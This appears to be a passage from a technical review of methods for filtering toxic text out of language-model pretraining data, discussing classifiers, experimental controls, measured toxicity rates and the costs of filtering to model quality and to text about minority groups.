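The simplest filter is a word blocklist. The developer searches each document for slurs, swear words and sexual terms, and removes any document with a match. This needs little computing power but ignores context. It can remove a history of racism that quotes a slur, and it keeps hateful pages that contain none of the listed words.

A classifier can take some context into account. The developer uses it to score every document and removes those that score above a threshold. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 this way, using Perspective at three thresholds. The last column is derived from the share of C4 that scored 0.5 or more, which was 0.6%.

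| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Documents removed | Share of removed documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 43% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 78% | 0.8% |

Nearly everything these filters removed was text that Perspective itself rated as more likely clean than toxic.

Prabhumoye and colleagues scored 2,000-token samples instead of whole documents, so that each score would apply to exactly the text the model trained on. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective uses only the first 501 characters of its input. If so, each score covers about 6% of a sample.

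Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model in place of a toxicity classifier. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered text and wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white-supremacist slogan. For each document *d*, they took an excerpt from the beginning, appended a trigger phrase *t*, and computed the probability that the model gave to the phrase. The document's score was the highest value over all the phrases:

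$$s(d) = \max_t \log p(t \mid d)$$

A racist slogan is more likely to follow a racist essay than a recipe, so a high score suggests that the document expresses views similar to the slogan's. Ngo and colleagues first applied a word blocklist, then removed documents scoring above −4.0, which made the dataset 3.7% smaller. Perspective did not flag most of the text that the method flagged. However, the score is based on a page's opening, and phrases about politics were better for identifying harmful text than phrases about sexism or homophobia. The method did not work reliably with models of 128 million and 355 million parameters.

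A developer working in several languages can instead remove a fixed share of each, for example the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages, using a separate classifier for each language. This avoids applying one threshold to scores that aren't comparable between languages. But the filter removes 5% of a language's documents regardless of how many are toxic. If 1% are toxic, at least four in five of the removed documents are clean, and if 8% are toxic, at least three-eighths of the toxic ones stay.

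All these methods judge a text by its content. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-Guide*, estimate what each training token does to the model. They use influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. They first train a model on the unfiltered text and collect about 10,000 toxic continuations of prompts, along with a set of clean ones. From these they compute *g*_tox, the average direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make the toxic continuations more likely, and *g*_safe, the same for the clean ones. A training token's score is

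$$S = -(g_{\text{tox}}-g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

Here *L* is the model's loss on the token, and −∇*L* is the direction in which training on the token moves the weights. The matrix *H* adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The score is high when learning the token raises the probability of toxic text more than that of clean text. Subtracting *g*_safe keeps common words such as "the" from scoring high.

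Coalson and colleagues then rank documents by how many tokens they have in the top 1% of scores and by the sum of those scores. Working down the ranking, they mark these tokens and their immediate neighbours until they have marked 2% of the corpus. They delete nothing. Instead, they train a new model with the sign of the loss reversed for the set *T* of marked tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

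Training with λ = 1, the value they use, makes the marked tokens less likely, whereas with λ = 0 the model would just not learn to predict them. Results with λ = 1 are not evidence of what removing text does. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor, though a smaller stand-in model and faster code cut this to 7.5 hours.

Filtering token by token is harder for toxicity than for a technical subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tests removing subjects such as medicine, points out that a model is still trained on the words used in toxic text, because they also appear in harmless contexts.

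Rewriting toxic text is an alternative to removing it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a large Llama model to rewrite the toxic sentences in a small corpus while preserving their meaning. This keeps the subject matter but may add the rewriting model's style and biases to the training data. Training on rewritten text may also affect how much a model writes. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that its model, trained on such text, sometimes produced only an end-of-sequence token. Counting these empty outputs as non-toxic lowers the measured toxicity rate even if the remaining text is no less toxic.

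### What filters remove by mistake

Ngo and colleagues had eleven people from their company label documents from the 10% that their method ranked highest. Only 9.4% were harmful, another 5.9% discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83% were harmless. Their final filter removed far less than this 10%, so its error rate was probably lower. Of the documents in the other 90%, 0.66% were harmful. By these figures, the top 10% held about 61% of all the harmful documents, so removing all of it would still have left more than a third of them in the corpus.

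*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, found an even higher share of questionable removals. The researchers ran two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this figure is not the false-positive share for web text in general. They also asked the annotators to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, which is a different question from whether it is toxic.

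The errors were uneven across groups. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list used for C4 matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It matched 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The list consists largely of sexual vocabulary, which probably explains much of the pattern.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) measured how many mentions of named people seven filters would remove from a 2024 web crawl. The table shows the results for six of the filters, for people from Western countries.

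| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women more often. Some of this may be intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor.

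The filters also disagreed about which sentences to remove. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so a result from one filter may not hold for another. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent developers do not release their filtering code, so outsiders cannot easily test their filters.

Quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, are not a substitute for toxicity filters. The quality filter modelled on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones, so harmful sentences became about 26% more common in the remaining text. If a developer compares two models but applies a quality filter to the pretraining text of only one, the comparison could hide the benefit of a toxicity filter.

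### Keeping the amount and kind of text the same

A fair test compares models with the same architecture, size and training settings, trained on the same number of tokens. If each model reads its corpus only once, the model trained on filtered text gets less training, which could explain any difference in toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text answered questions less well, and they acknowledge that having less data may be the reason.

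Welbl and colleagues trained every model for 300,000 steps with the same batch size. This equalises the amount of training, but a model with a smaller corpus sees each document more often. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. However, their strictest filter left only 22% of the documents, so the models still differed greatly in the variety of text they saw.

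Replacing the removed text with clean text avoids both problems. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the 4.14% of samples they removed, and Coalson and colleagues did the same for the filtered models they used for comparison. The replacement should come from the same sources as the removed text. If a filter removes 18% of one book collection and the replacement is general web text, the model also learns to write fewer stories. Its toxicity rate could then change because the classifier scores stories differently from web pages.

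A random-removal control tests whether the choice of removed text matters. The researcher trains a third model after removing as much text as the filter did, but at random, and adding the same replacement text, if any. If the filtered model is less toxic than this control, neither the amount of text removed nor the replacement text can be the reason.

Trhlik and colleagues used this kind of control with a corpus in which about 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. The study measured bias rather than toxicity, and its models resembled BERT, which fills in missing words and is not designed to write text from an empty prompt. The same design would work equally well for an unprompted toxicity test.

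The control should have the same number of tokens removed as the filtered corpus, rather than the same number of documents. In the Pile, another public corpus, Longpre and colleagues found that the documents scoring as toxic were 3.5 times as long as average. If such documents made up 4% of a corpus, they would hold 14% of its text, while a random 4% of documents would hold only about 4%.

For a strict filter, the control should also remove text from the whole corpus, not just from the unflagged part. A threshold of 0.1 removes 43% of C4. Removing that much unflagged text would raise the toxic share of the remainder from 0.6% to about 1.05%, which would make the filter look better than it is. Trhlik and colleagues removed little text, so the same effect would have raised the toxic share only from about 3.4% to 3.5%.

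Even with these precautions, a filter may lower the measured toxicity rate by removing a subject that the classifier misjudges. A further control could remove harmless documents on the same subjects as the flagged ones, for example documents from the same websites.

### Repeated training runs and model size

Two models trained on identical text can differ because they started from different random weights or read the text in a different order. Suppose an unfiltered model has a toxicity rate of 0.70% and a filtered one has 0.60%, each estimated from 100,000 passages. The difference is nearly three times its sampling error, so the two models' rates almost certainly differ. But if repeated training runs on the same text typically varied by 0.08 percentage points, a gap of 0.10 points between two single runs would not be surprising even if filtering had no effect.

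This may have affected Welbl and colleagues' results. The unprompted toxicity probability was 0.09 with a filter threshold of 0.2 and 0.11 with the stricter threshold of 0.1. Rounding, sampling error or variation between training runs might explain why the stricter filter gave the higher probability, and one run per filter isn't enough to determine which.

Training each version with at least three seeds would give a rough idea of this variation, and it is practical with small models. Each of Trhlik and colleagues' runs took just over 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT model. They used four seeds to test another change to the data, adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped, and found only minor variation. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much an unprompted toxicity rate would vary.

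The models must also be the same size. Coalson and colleagues trained unfiltered models from the Pythia family on the same billion tokens. On RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity probability rose from 0.560 at 160 million parameters to 0.575 at 410 million and 0.591 at 1 billion. Comparing a small filtered model with a large unfiltered one on this test would therefore exaggerate the filter's benefit. On BOLD, a set of prompts about demographic groups, the probability fell from 0.217 to 0.186 over the same range. The Gopher researchers found that toxicity in unprompted samples didn't increase with size. Since the effect of size depends on the test, a researcher can't simply correct for it. Prabhumoye and colleagues instead repeated their comparison at 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which also shows whether a filter's benefit holds in a larger model.

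### Filtering and grading with one classifier

Welbl and colleagues considered filtering with a different classifier but chose Perspective because it most closely matched their automatic evaluation. Prabhumoye and colleagues also used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. Using the same classifier for both can exaggerate the benefit of filtering. The filtered model produces less of the abuse that the classifier detects, but also less of the harmless text that it wrongly flags, and both reductions lower the measured toxicity. Abuse that the classifier misses stays in the training data and is missed again in the model's output.

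Suppose an unfiltered model writes 10,000 passages, of which 100 are abusive. The classifier flags 60 of the abusive passages, misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. Suppose also that filtering the pretraining text halves the numbers of correctly and wrongly flagged passages but leaves the number of missed ones unchanged. Flagged passages then fall from 110 to 55, or by 50%, but abusive passages fall only from 100 to 70, or by 30%.

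Coalson and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They filtered training text with Detoxify, then scored the trained models' prompted output with both Detoxify and ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier designed to detect implied hostility. Across four models, the toxicity probability fell by 40–46% according to Detoxify but only 27–30% according to ToxiGen-RoBERTa. A word blocklist, which did not use Detoxify, also appeared less effective when scored with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, reducing toxicity by 19–21% instead of 24–30%. The measured benefit shrank by about a quarter for the blocklist and about a third for the Detoxify filter. Most of the gap between the two classifiers therefore seems to come from what ToxiGen-RoBERTa detects, and a smaller part from using Detoxify for both filtering and scoring.

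The classifier that grades toxicity should have different training data and a different developer from the one that filters the pretraining text. Detoxify and Perspective are a poor pair because Detoxify was trained on public datasets from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. Dolma's classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's datasets. The same concern applies to influence-based methods, since Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify to choose the toxic examples that guide IF-Guide. Classifiers with different training data may still share some errors, so the researcher should also hand-label passages from the filtered model and the random-removal control.

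## What filtering does to the measured rate

Filtering the pretraining text lowers the unprompted toxicity rate. In the most direct experiment so far, removing 15% of a web corpus cut the share of generated passages that were toxic by nearly half, and removing 78% cut it by about three-quarters. Several other experiments support this less strongly, because the models differed in more than their training text or the researchers changed the text only late in training.

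### Comparing models that learned from different text

In Gehman and colleagues' unprompted tests, the toxicity of existing models was consistent with their training text. GPT-1 reached high toxicity scores after the fewest samples, and 9.1% of a sample of 100,000 sentences from its training books scored as toxic. GPT-2 and CTRL, whose training texts overlap far more with each other than with GPT-1's books, had similar scores. GPT-3 also scored much like GPT-2 despite being over a thousand times larger, possibly because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. CTRL was clearly less toxic when generation started from its Wikipedia token.

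These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training text, because the models also differ in size, tokenizer, training procedure and starting token. Size alone may matter. Gehman and colleagues also tested the medium version of GPT-2, which was trained on the same text as the smallest version but has nearly three times as many parameters. Its unprompted toxicity probability was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the smallest version, so its per-sample rate was about 50% higher. If two models trained on the same text can differ that much, a similar gap between GPT-1 and GPT-2 would be weak evidence about the effect of training on books rather than web pages. The 9.1% figure is also hard to compare with the 4.3% for GPT-2's corpus, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of documents.

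The CTRL result doesn't test the effect of training data, because both settings use the same model and differ only in the first token. Gehman and colleagues at one point describe the Wikipedia setting as trained on Wikipedia alone, and Ngo and colleagues later cite it as evidence about models trained that way. CTRL was actually trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia together, and the token only determines which of these sources it imitates. The result shows that a model trained on plenty of toxic text can generate mostly clean passages if its first token corresponds to a clean source.

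### Further training on clean or toxic text

A better test starts from one model and changes only the text used to train it further. Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining the smallest GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText, making three passes over them. One version used the documents with the lowest Perspective scores, roughly the bottom 2%. Another used the same number of documents with the highest scores, which included most of the documents in OpenWebText that score as toxic.

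| Model | Unprompted toxicity probability | Per-sample toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 1.6% |
| After further training on the least toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.38% |
| After further training on the most toxic documents | 0.93 | 10% |

The two versions had the same starting weights and the same amount of extra training, so the opposite results must come from the documents. This is good evidence that even a fairly small amount of training text can affect the unprompted rate.

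Further training GPT-2 on clean documents is weaker evidence about filtering. The clean documents had an average toxicity score of 0.021, and none scored above 0.032, so they are among the mildest pages on the web and may also differ in subject from ordinary pages. A filter that removes only the worst documents leaves a very different corpus. GPT-2 had also learned from toxic text before this training, and Gehman and colleagues question whether further training can make a model fully forget it.

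The toxic version also shows why a model's rate can differ from the toxic share of its training text. Almost every document in its extra training text scored about 0.5 or higher, but only one in ten of the passages it generated did. Those passages were at most 20 tokens long, and an abusive page can open harmlessly. The model had also kept much of what it learned from GPT-2's original corpus.

### Pretraining on filtered text from the start

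In the central experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained the same design from scratch on three filtered versions of C4. They removed every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, using one cutoff for each version. They drew 100,000 unprompted passages from each model and tested it on RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the toxicity probability for 25 samples of up to 20 tokens, with the unprompted figures converted to per-sample rates.

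| Documents removed | C4 kept | Unprompted | Unprompted, per sample | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.70% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.38% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.47% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.16% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

They repeated the measurement with passages of up to 100 tokens, cutting off unfinished sentences.

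| Documents removed | Unprompted | Unprompted, per sample | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.51% | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.12% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Above 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.33% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Above 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02% or less | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Each filtered model was less toxic than the unfiltered one in every column of both tables. These 18 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only four models, but it would be surprising if variation between training runs had produced all 18 differences. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) instead added toxic text to the pretraining data and found that the base model's toxicity kept rising as the amount grew.

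The experiment had no random-removal control, so it can't separate the effect of removing toxic documents from that of having a smaller, less varied corpus. It also used Perspective for both filtering and grading, which probably exaggerates the benefit, and some of the passages Perspective still flagged were false positives. Human ratings provide some evidence that toxicity did fall. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, average human toxicity ratings under the strictest filter fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in white-aligned English. With 100 samples per group and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, these falls are only suggestive.

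After the mildest filtering, the short passages were still toxic more than half as often as before. This is surprising, because the filter removed every document that Perspective rated more likely toxic than not, along with many it rated clean. One reason may be that the filter used one score for each whole document. A long, mild page with one abusive paragraph can get a low score, and if Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report, abuse further down has no effect. The short passages probably also contained words cut off in a misleading place, which filtering can't prevent. In the longer passages, the same filter reduced measured toxicity by about three-quarters.

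Filtering the model's output lowered these scores more than filtering its training text. Welbl and colleagues tested output filtering on the model trained on unfiltered text. The model generated up to four passages, a separate classifier scored each one, and the system returned the first to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring if none did. For 20-token passages, this gave toxicity probabilities of 0.01 unprompted, 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones, all lower than with the strictest training filter. Combining the two methods reduced the figure for toxic prompts to 0.08. However, output filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the original rate.

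### Why the middle filter broke the order

The model trained with a threshold of 0.1 had less toxic training text than the one trained with 0.2, but its unprompted rate was higher. Chance in drawing the samples is unlikely to explain the difference between these two particular models. For short passages, the toxicity probabilities of 0.09 and 0.11 correspond to about 380 and 470 toxic passages in 100,000, a gap of three standard errors. Rounding could shrink that gap to about one and a half standard errors. For longer passages, the gap is between about 120 and 330 toxic passages, and rounding could not shrink it that far.

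The stricter filter may not have caused the difference. Welbl and colleagues report only one model for each threshold, probably because each took about five days to train on 128 of Google's specialised processors. Variation between training runs could therefore explain the order, and the longer passages don't rule that out because they came from the same two models.

The prompted results suggest that the problem is specific to unprompted text. The model with the threshold of 0.1 was less toxic than the one with 0.2 on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, at both lengths. All unprompted passages start from the same prediction about how documents begin. If one training run happened to make one kind of opening slightly more common, and Perspective tended to flag it, the unprompted rate would rise while the prompted rates would barely change. An extra 210 passages in 100,000 is only 0.2% of the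 output, so a single recurring type of page could account for it.

Results with the output filter give some indication of what those passages were. With the filter, the unprompted toxicity probability for longer passages was 0.00 for the unfiltered model and for the models with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.05. For the model with a threshold of 0.1 it was 0.02, which corresponds to about 80 passages in 100,000. Perspective flagged these passages even though the other classifier had scored them as clean, or at least as the cleanest of four. They may have been harmless text that Perspective misjudged, or abuse that the other classifier missed. Reading a few dozen of them would show which, but the human raters in the study saw only prompted text.

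This result therefore doesn't show that stricter filtering backfires, and the four points aren't reliable enough to draw a curve of toxicity against filter strength. The difference between no filter and the strictest filter is large enough to trust, but establishing the order of the two intermediate filters would take several training runs per threshold.

### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

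A developer can also keep the toxic text and label it, so that the model learns to tell it apart from the rest. Korbak and colleagues compared this with filtering using models of GPT-2's smallest size and 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. To label the text, they put a "good" or "bad" tag before nearly every sentence according to its Detoxify score. To filter it, they averaged the sentence scores in each document, discarded documents with an average above about 0.0008, and repeated the remaining ones until the model had seen the same number of tokens. This cut-off was so low that the filter also removed a lot of non-toxic text.

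Labelling gave the lowest unprompted toxicity, with the mean score falling from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and filtering came second. Both scores were still falling at the end of training. Detoxify scores determined the tags and the document selection, and also measured the toxicity of the output, so the size of both improvements is uncertain. The comparison between the two methods is fairer because they share this weakness.

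The result shows that a low unprompted rate does not require clean training text. The labelled model was trained on all the toxic sentences and learned to predict them after a "bad" tag. Its low score is for text generated after a "good" tag, much as CTRL's low score is for text generated after a Wikipedia token. The unprompted rate alone doesn't show whether a developer removed the toxic text or trained the model to distinguish it from other text.

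Labelling did much worse in an earlier test by Gehman and colleagues. They continued GPT-2's training on a random sample of documents, each tagged as toxic or non-toxic, and then began generation with the non-toxic tag. The unprompted toxicity probability fell only from 0.33 to 0.26, compared with 0.09 after further training on the cleanest documents. Several differences could explain this. They added the tags only after GPT-2's pretraining, and only about one document in fifty in a random sample would have been toxic, so almost every document would have had the non-toxic tag. They also tagged whole documents, whereas Korbak and colleagues found that tagging individual sentences worked substantially better.

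### Experiments that used only prompts

Two other studies trained models from scratch on filtered text but tested them only with prompts, so neither gives an unprompted rate. They do show whether the effect of filtering holds for other methods and models. The figures below are for RealToxicityPrompts, which both studies used.

Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters. Perspective's maximum toxicity score, from 5,000 generated texts per model, was 0.93 without filtering and 0.88 with a word blocklist. It fell to 0.78 when they also removed documents that made their trigger phrases likely. They did not use Perspective to choose these documents, and it did not flag most of them, so the fall is unlikely to come from using one classifier for both filtering and grading.

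They also trained a separate model for each of the four trigger phrases, which gave maximum scores of 0.75, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.84. If they used the same cut-off throughout, filtering with all four phrases removed every document that any single phrase removed, so it should have produced the lowest score. But two of the single-phrase models scored lower than the model filtered with all four. As with the middle filter in the C4 experiment, differences of a few hundredths between single training runs are not a reliable guide to which filter is better.

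In newer tests, Coalson and colleagues trained models from the Pythia and Llama families on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeated four times. They removed documents that contained a word on a blocklist or scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, and replaced them with clean text. The table shows the toxicity probability for 25 continuations per prompt, as graded by Detoxify. The last column shows results for their own method, IF-Guide, which penalises the model for predicting the tokens that contribute most to toxicity.

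| Model | Unfiltered | Word blocklist | Detoxify filter | IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.560 | 0.390 | 0.304 | 0.054 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.575 | 0.424 | 0.334 | 0.085 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.591 | 0.448 | 0.357 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.593 | 0.422 | 0.350 | 0.085 |

The methods rank in the same order for all four models, which is stronger evidence for that ranking than one training run per method would be.

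How much filtering lowers toxicity depends heavily on how the documents are chosen. In a preliminary test, Coalson and colleagues used standard influence functions to find the documents that seemed to contribute most to toxic output, removed them and retrained the smallest Pythia model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half lowered it by only 33%. Many documents ranked high because of common words and punctuation. IF-Guide does far better, partly because it selects toxic tokens more carefully and partly because it trains the model against them instead of removing them.

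### Changing the text from the start or near the end

Studies disagree on whether cleaner text at the end of training works as well as cleaner text throughout, which matters because pretraining a model again is expensive. Korbak and colleagues switched ordinary models to labelled text after 50% or 90% of their training tokens. Neither became as clean as the model trained with labels from the beginning, and the later switch gave the worse result.

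In contrast, Ngo and colleagues found little difference between switching to heavier filtering late in training and using it from the start. They took the model trained on blocklist-filtered text and trained it for another 30,000 steps on the more heavily filtered text. Its maximum toxicity fell from 0.88 to 0.80, close to the 0.78 of the model trained only on the more heavily filtered text. IF-Guide also worked well when Coalson and colleagues applied it to finished base models. It reduced the toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, compared with 6.8 to 10.4 when they used it throughout pretraining.

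The two papers may disagree partly because they measured toxicity differently. Korbak and colleagues used the mean score of unprompted passages, which can keep falling by large factors even when toxicity is already rare. Ngo and colleagues used the maximum score, which changes little until most of the toxicity has gone. A difference that looks small in the maximum could therefore be large in the mean.

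### Why unprompted and prompted results differ

The results of the two tests differ most clearly for CTRL. With no prompt, its Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the others. With toxic prompts, that setting's toxicity probability was 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the web setting and 0.88 for GPT-2.

A starting token affects only the model's first guess about what kind of document it is writing, and the words of a prompt can quickly overrule that guess. Bayes' rule shows how. If the text could come from either the web or Wikipedia, then

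$$\frac{P(\text{web}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{Wikipedia}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(\text{web})}{P(\text{Wikipedia})}\times\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{web})}{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{Wikipedia})}$$

Suppose the Wikipedia token leaves a 5% chance that the text is ordinary web writing, and the prompt is 100 times as likely to appear on a web page as in an encyclopedia. The odds of web writing then rise from 5:95 to 500:95, or 84%. A model that predicts text well should behave roughly as if it made this calculation, though it doesn't do so explicitly. The same reasoning explains why CTRL lost most of its advantage even on harmless prompts, since all the prompts came from OpenWebText and read like web writing.

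Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of their five original settings produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but opened a quotation or stopped partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of", that often ends in a swear word. A model trained on enough examples of such a phrase will tend to complete it, whatever its usual style.

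Unlike a starting token, filtering changes what the model has learned. If abuse is rare in the training text, the model is less likely to start writing it and has also learned less about how to continue it. Filtering should therefore reduce toxicity on prompts too, and in the C4 experiment it did. The reduction can look smaller than it is on toxic prompts, because their toxicity probability started at 0.87, close to the maximum of 1.

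One way to allow for this is to convert all the figures to per-sample rates. For prompted tests this requires pretending that every prompt has the same rate, so the results below are only rough.

| Change | Fall in unprompted rate | Fall on non-toxic prompts | Fall on toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL: Wikipedia token instead of web token | Large, but no exact figure | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-2: further training on the cleanest documents | 76% | 60% | 57% |
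| C4 model: documents above 0.2 removed | 46% | 43% | 50% |
| C4 model: documents above 0.05 removed | 77% | 68% | 73% |

By this estimate, the gap is wide for the starting token, moderate for further training and small for filtering from the start. One would expect this order if the tests' results differ most when a model can still write abuse and has only become less likely to start. The evidence is weak because it comes from three different models and depends on a false assumption about the prompts. A researcher who had the number of toxic continuations for each prompt could calculate the real rates and check whether the order holds.

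A filtered model can still be unsafe to prompt even when the relative gap is small. Under the strictest filter, only about one in 600 unprompted passages was toxic, but 41% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 short attempts. Searching for bad prompts can draw out much more toxic text than using a fixed set. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write sentence beginnings likely to draw out offensive text over ten rounds, using the most successful ones as examples for the next round. The worst prompt it found for the ordinary model produced continuations with an average toxicity score of 0.96. For the labelled model, the worst prompt's average was 0.16, still about 145 times the model's unprompted average. The filtered model was also more resistant than the ordinary one, but the scores of both were still rising after the tenth round.

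Two models can also have different unprompted rates but score about the same on prompts. The medium GPT-2 had a clearly higher unprompted rate than the small one, but their toxicity probabilities on prompts were almost identical, at 0.47 each on non-toxic prompts and 0.85 and 0.87 on toxic ones. The C4 model with the threshold of 0.1 had a similar pattern. An unprompted rate depends on a single starting point, so a modest change in how often a model opens with one kind of page can shift it, whereas a set of 100,000 prompts averages over many starting points. When a filter appears to change only the unprompted rate, researchers should check which openings account for the difference before crediting the filter.

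## What filtering costs and whether its benefit lasts

A model trained on filtered text predicts text less well than a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. Welbl and colleagues measured the difference in their C4 experiment using the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. On C4 as a whole, the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the strictest filter, which removed documents scoring above 0.05, had roughly the same loss as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage from a novel, was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% without filtering.

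The loss rose much more on toxic text than on clean text. The table shows the loss on C4 documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, on C4 documents it scored at 0.5 or above, and on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Clean documents | Toxic documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Documents above 0.2 removed | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Documents above 0.1 removed | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
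| Documents above 0.05 removed | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

Under the strictest filter, the loss on toxic documents rose by 0.90, so the model typically gave each token about 41% of its former probability (*e*^−0.90), compared with 84% on clean documents. Most developers would not consider poor prediction of abuse a drawback, since that is the filter's purpose. On clean documents and Wikipedia articles, the strictly filtered model still did slightly better than the model a third its size, and the two milder filters hardly affected the loss on clean documents. The comparison with the smaller model therefore overstates the damage for most uses.

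The LAMBADA result is harder to dismiss, because most developers want a model to handle ordinary fiction. The filter may have removed a lot of it, since books and stories score as toxic more often than most text. The model also had 78% fewer documents to learn from. Even so, people rated its output about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the standard model's, with differences of at most 1%, 4% and 1% respectively.

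### Text about and by minority groups

Filtering hurt prediction most for text about and by minority groups, as one would expect from filters that wrongly remove such text more often. In two cases, it created a disadvantage that the standard model did not have. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about the women. The standard model also predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but among the ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for sentences about Hispanic Americans.

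Filtering widened the gap in the model's loss between dialects. The standard model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering raised the loss on African-American English more. Only about 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English, so a filter that wrongly removes some of them leaves the model very little of the dialect to learn from.

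Loss can also miss this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on a model's output. If the filter accepts any given text of *n* tokens with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

An output filter that blocked 99% of all 100-token passages about women would raise the loss on those passages by at most 0.046, which is less than the increase the strictest training filter caused on clean documents. Similar problems are expected with filters on training text. A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a filter can be unfair and still produce only a small gap.

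### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. They measured toxicity probability with 25 continuations per prompt. They also trained each model further on labelled examples and tested how well it recognised toxic text. To test question answering, they trained each model on one set of questions and tested it on about 30 sets.

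The table shows the results for C4. The last two columns give the average change in performance relative to the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 84.3% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
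| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
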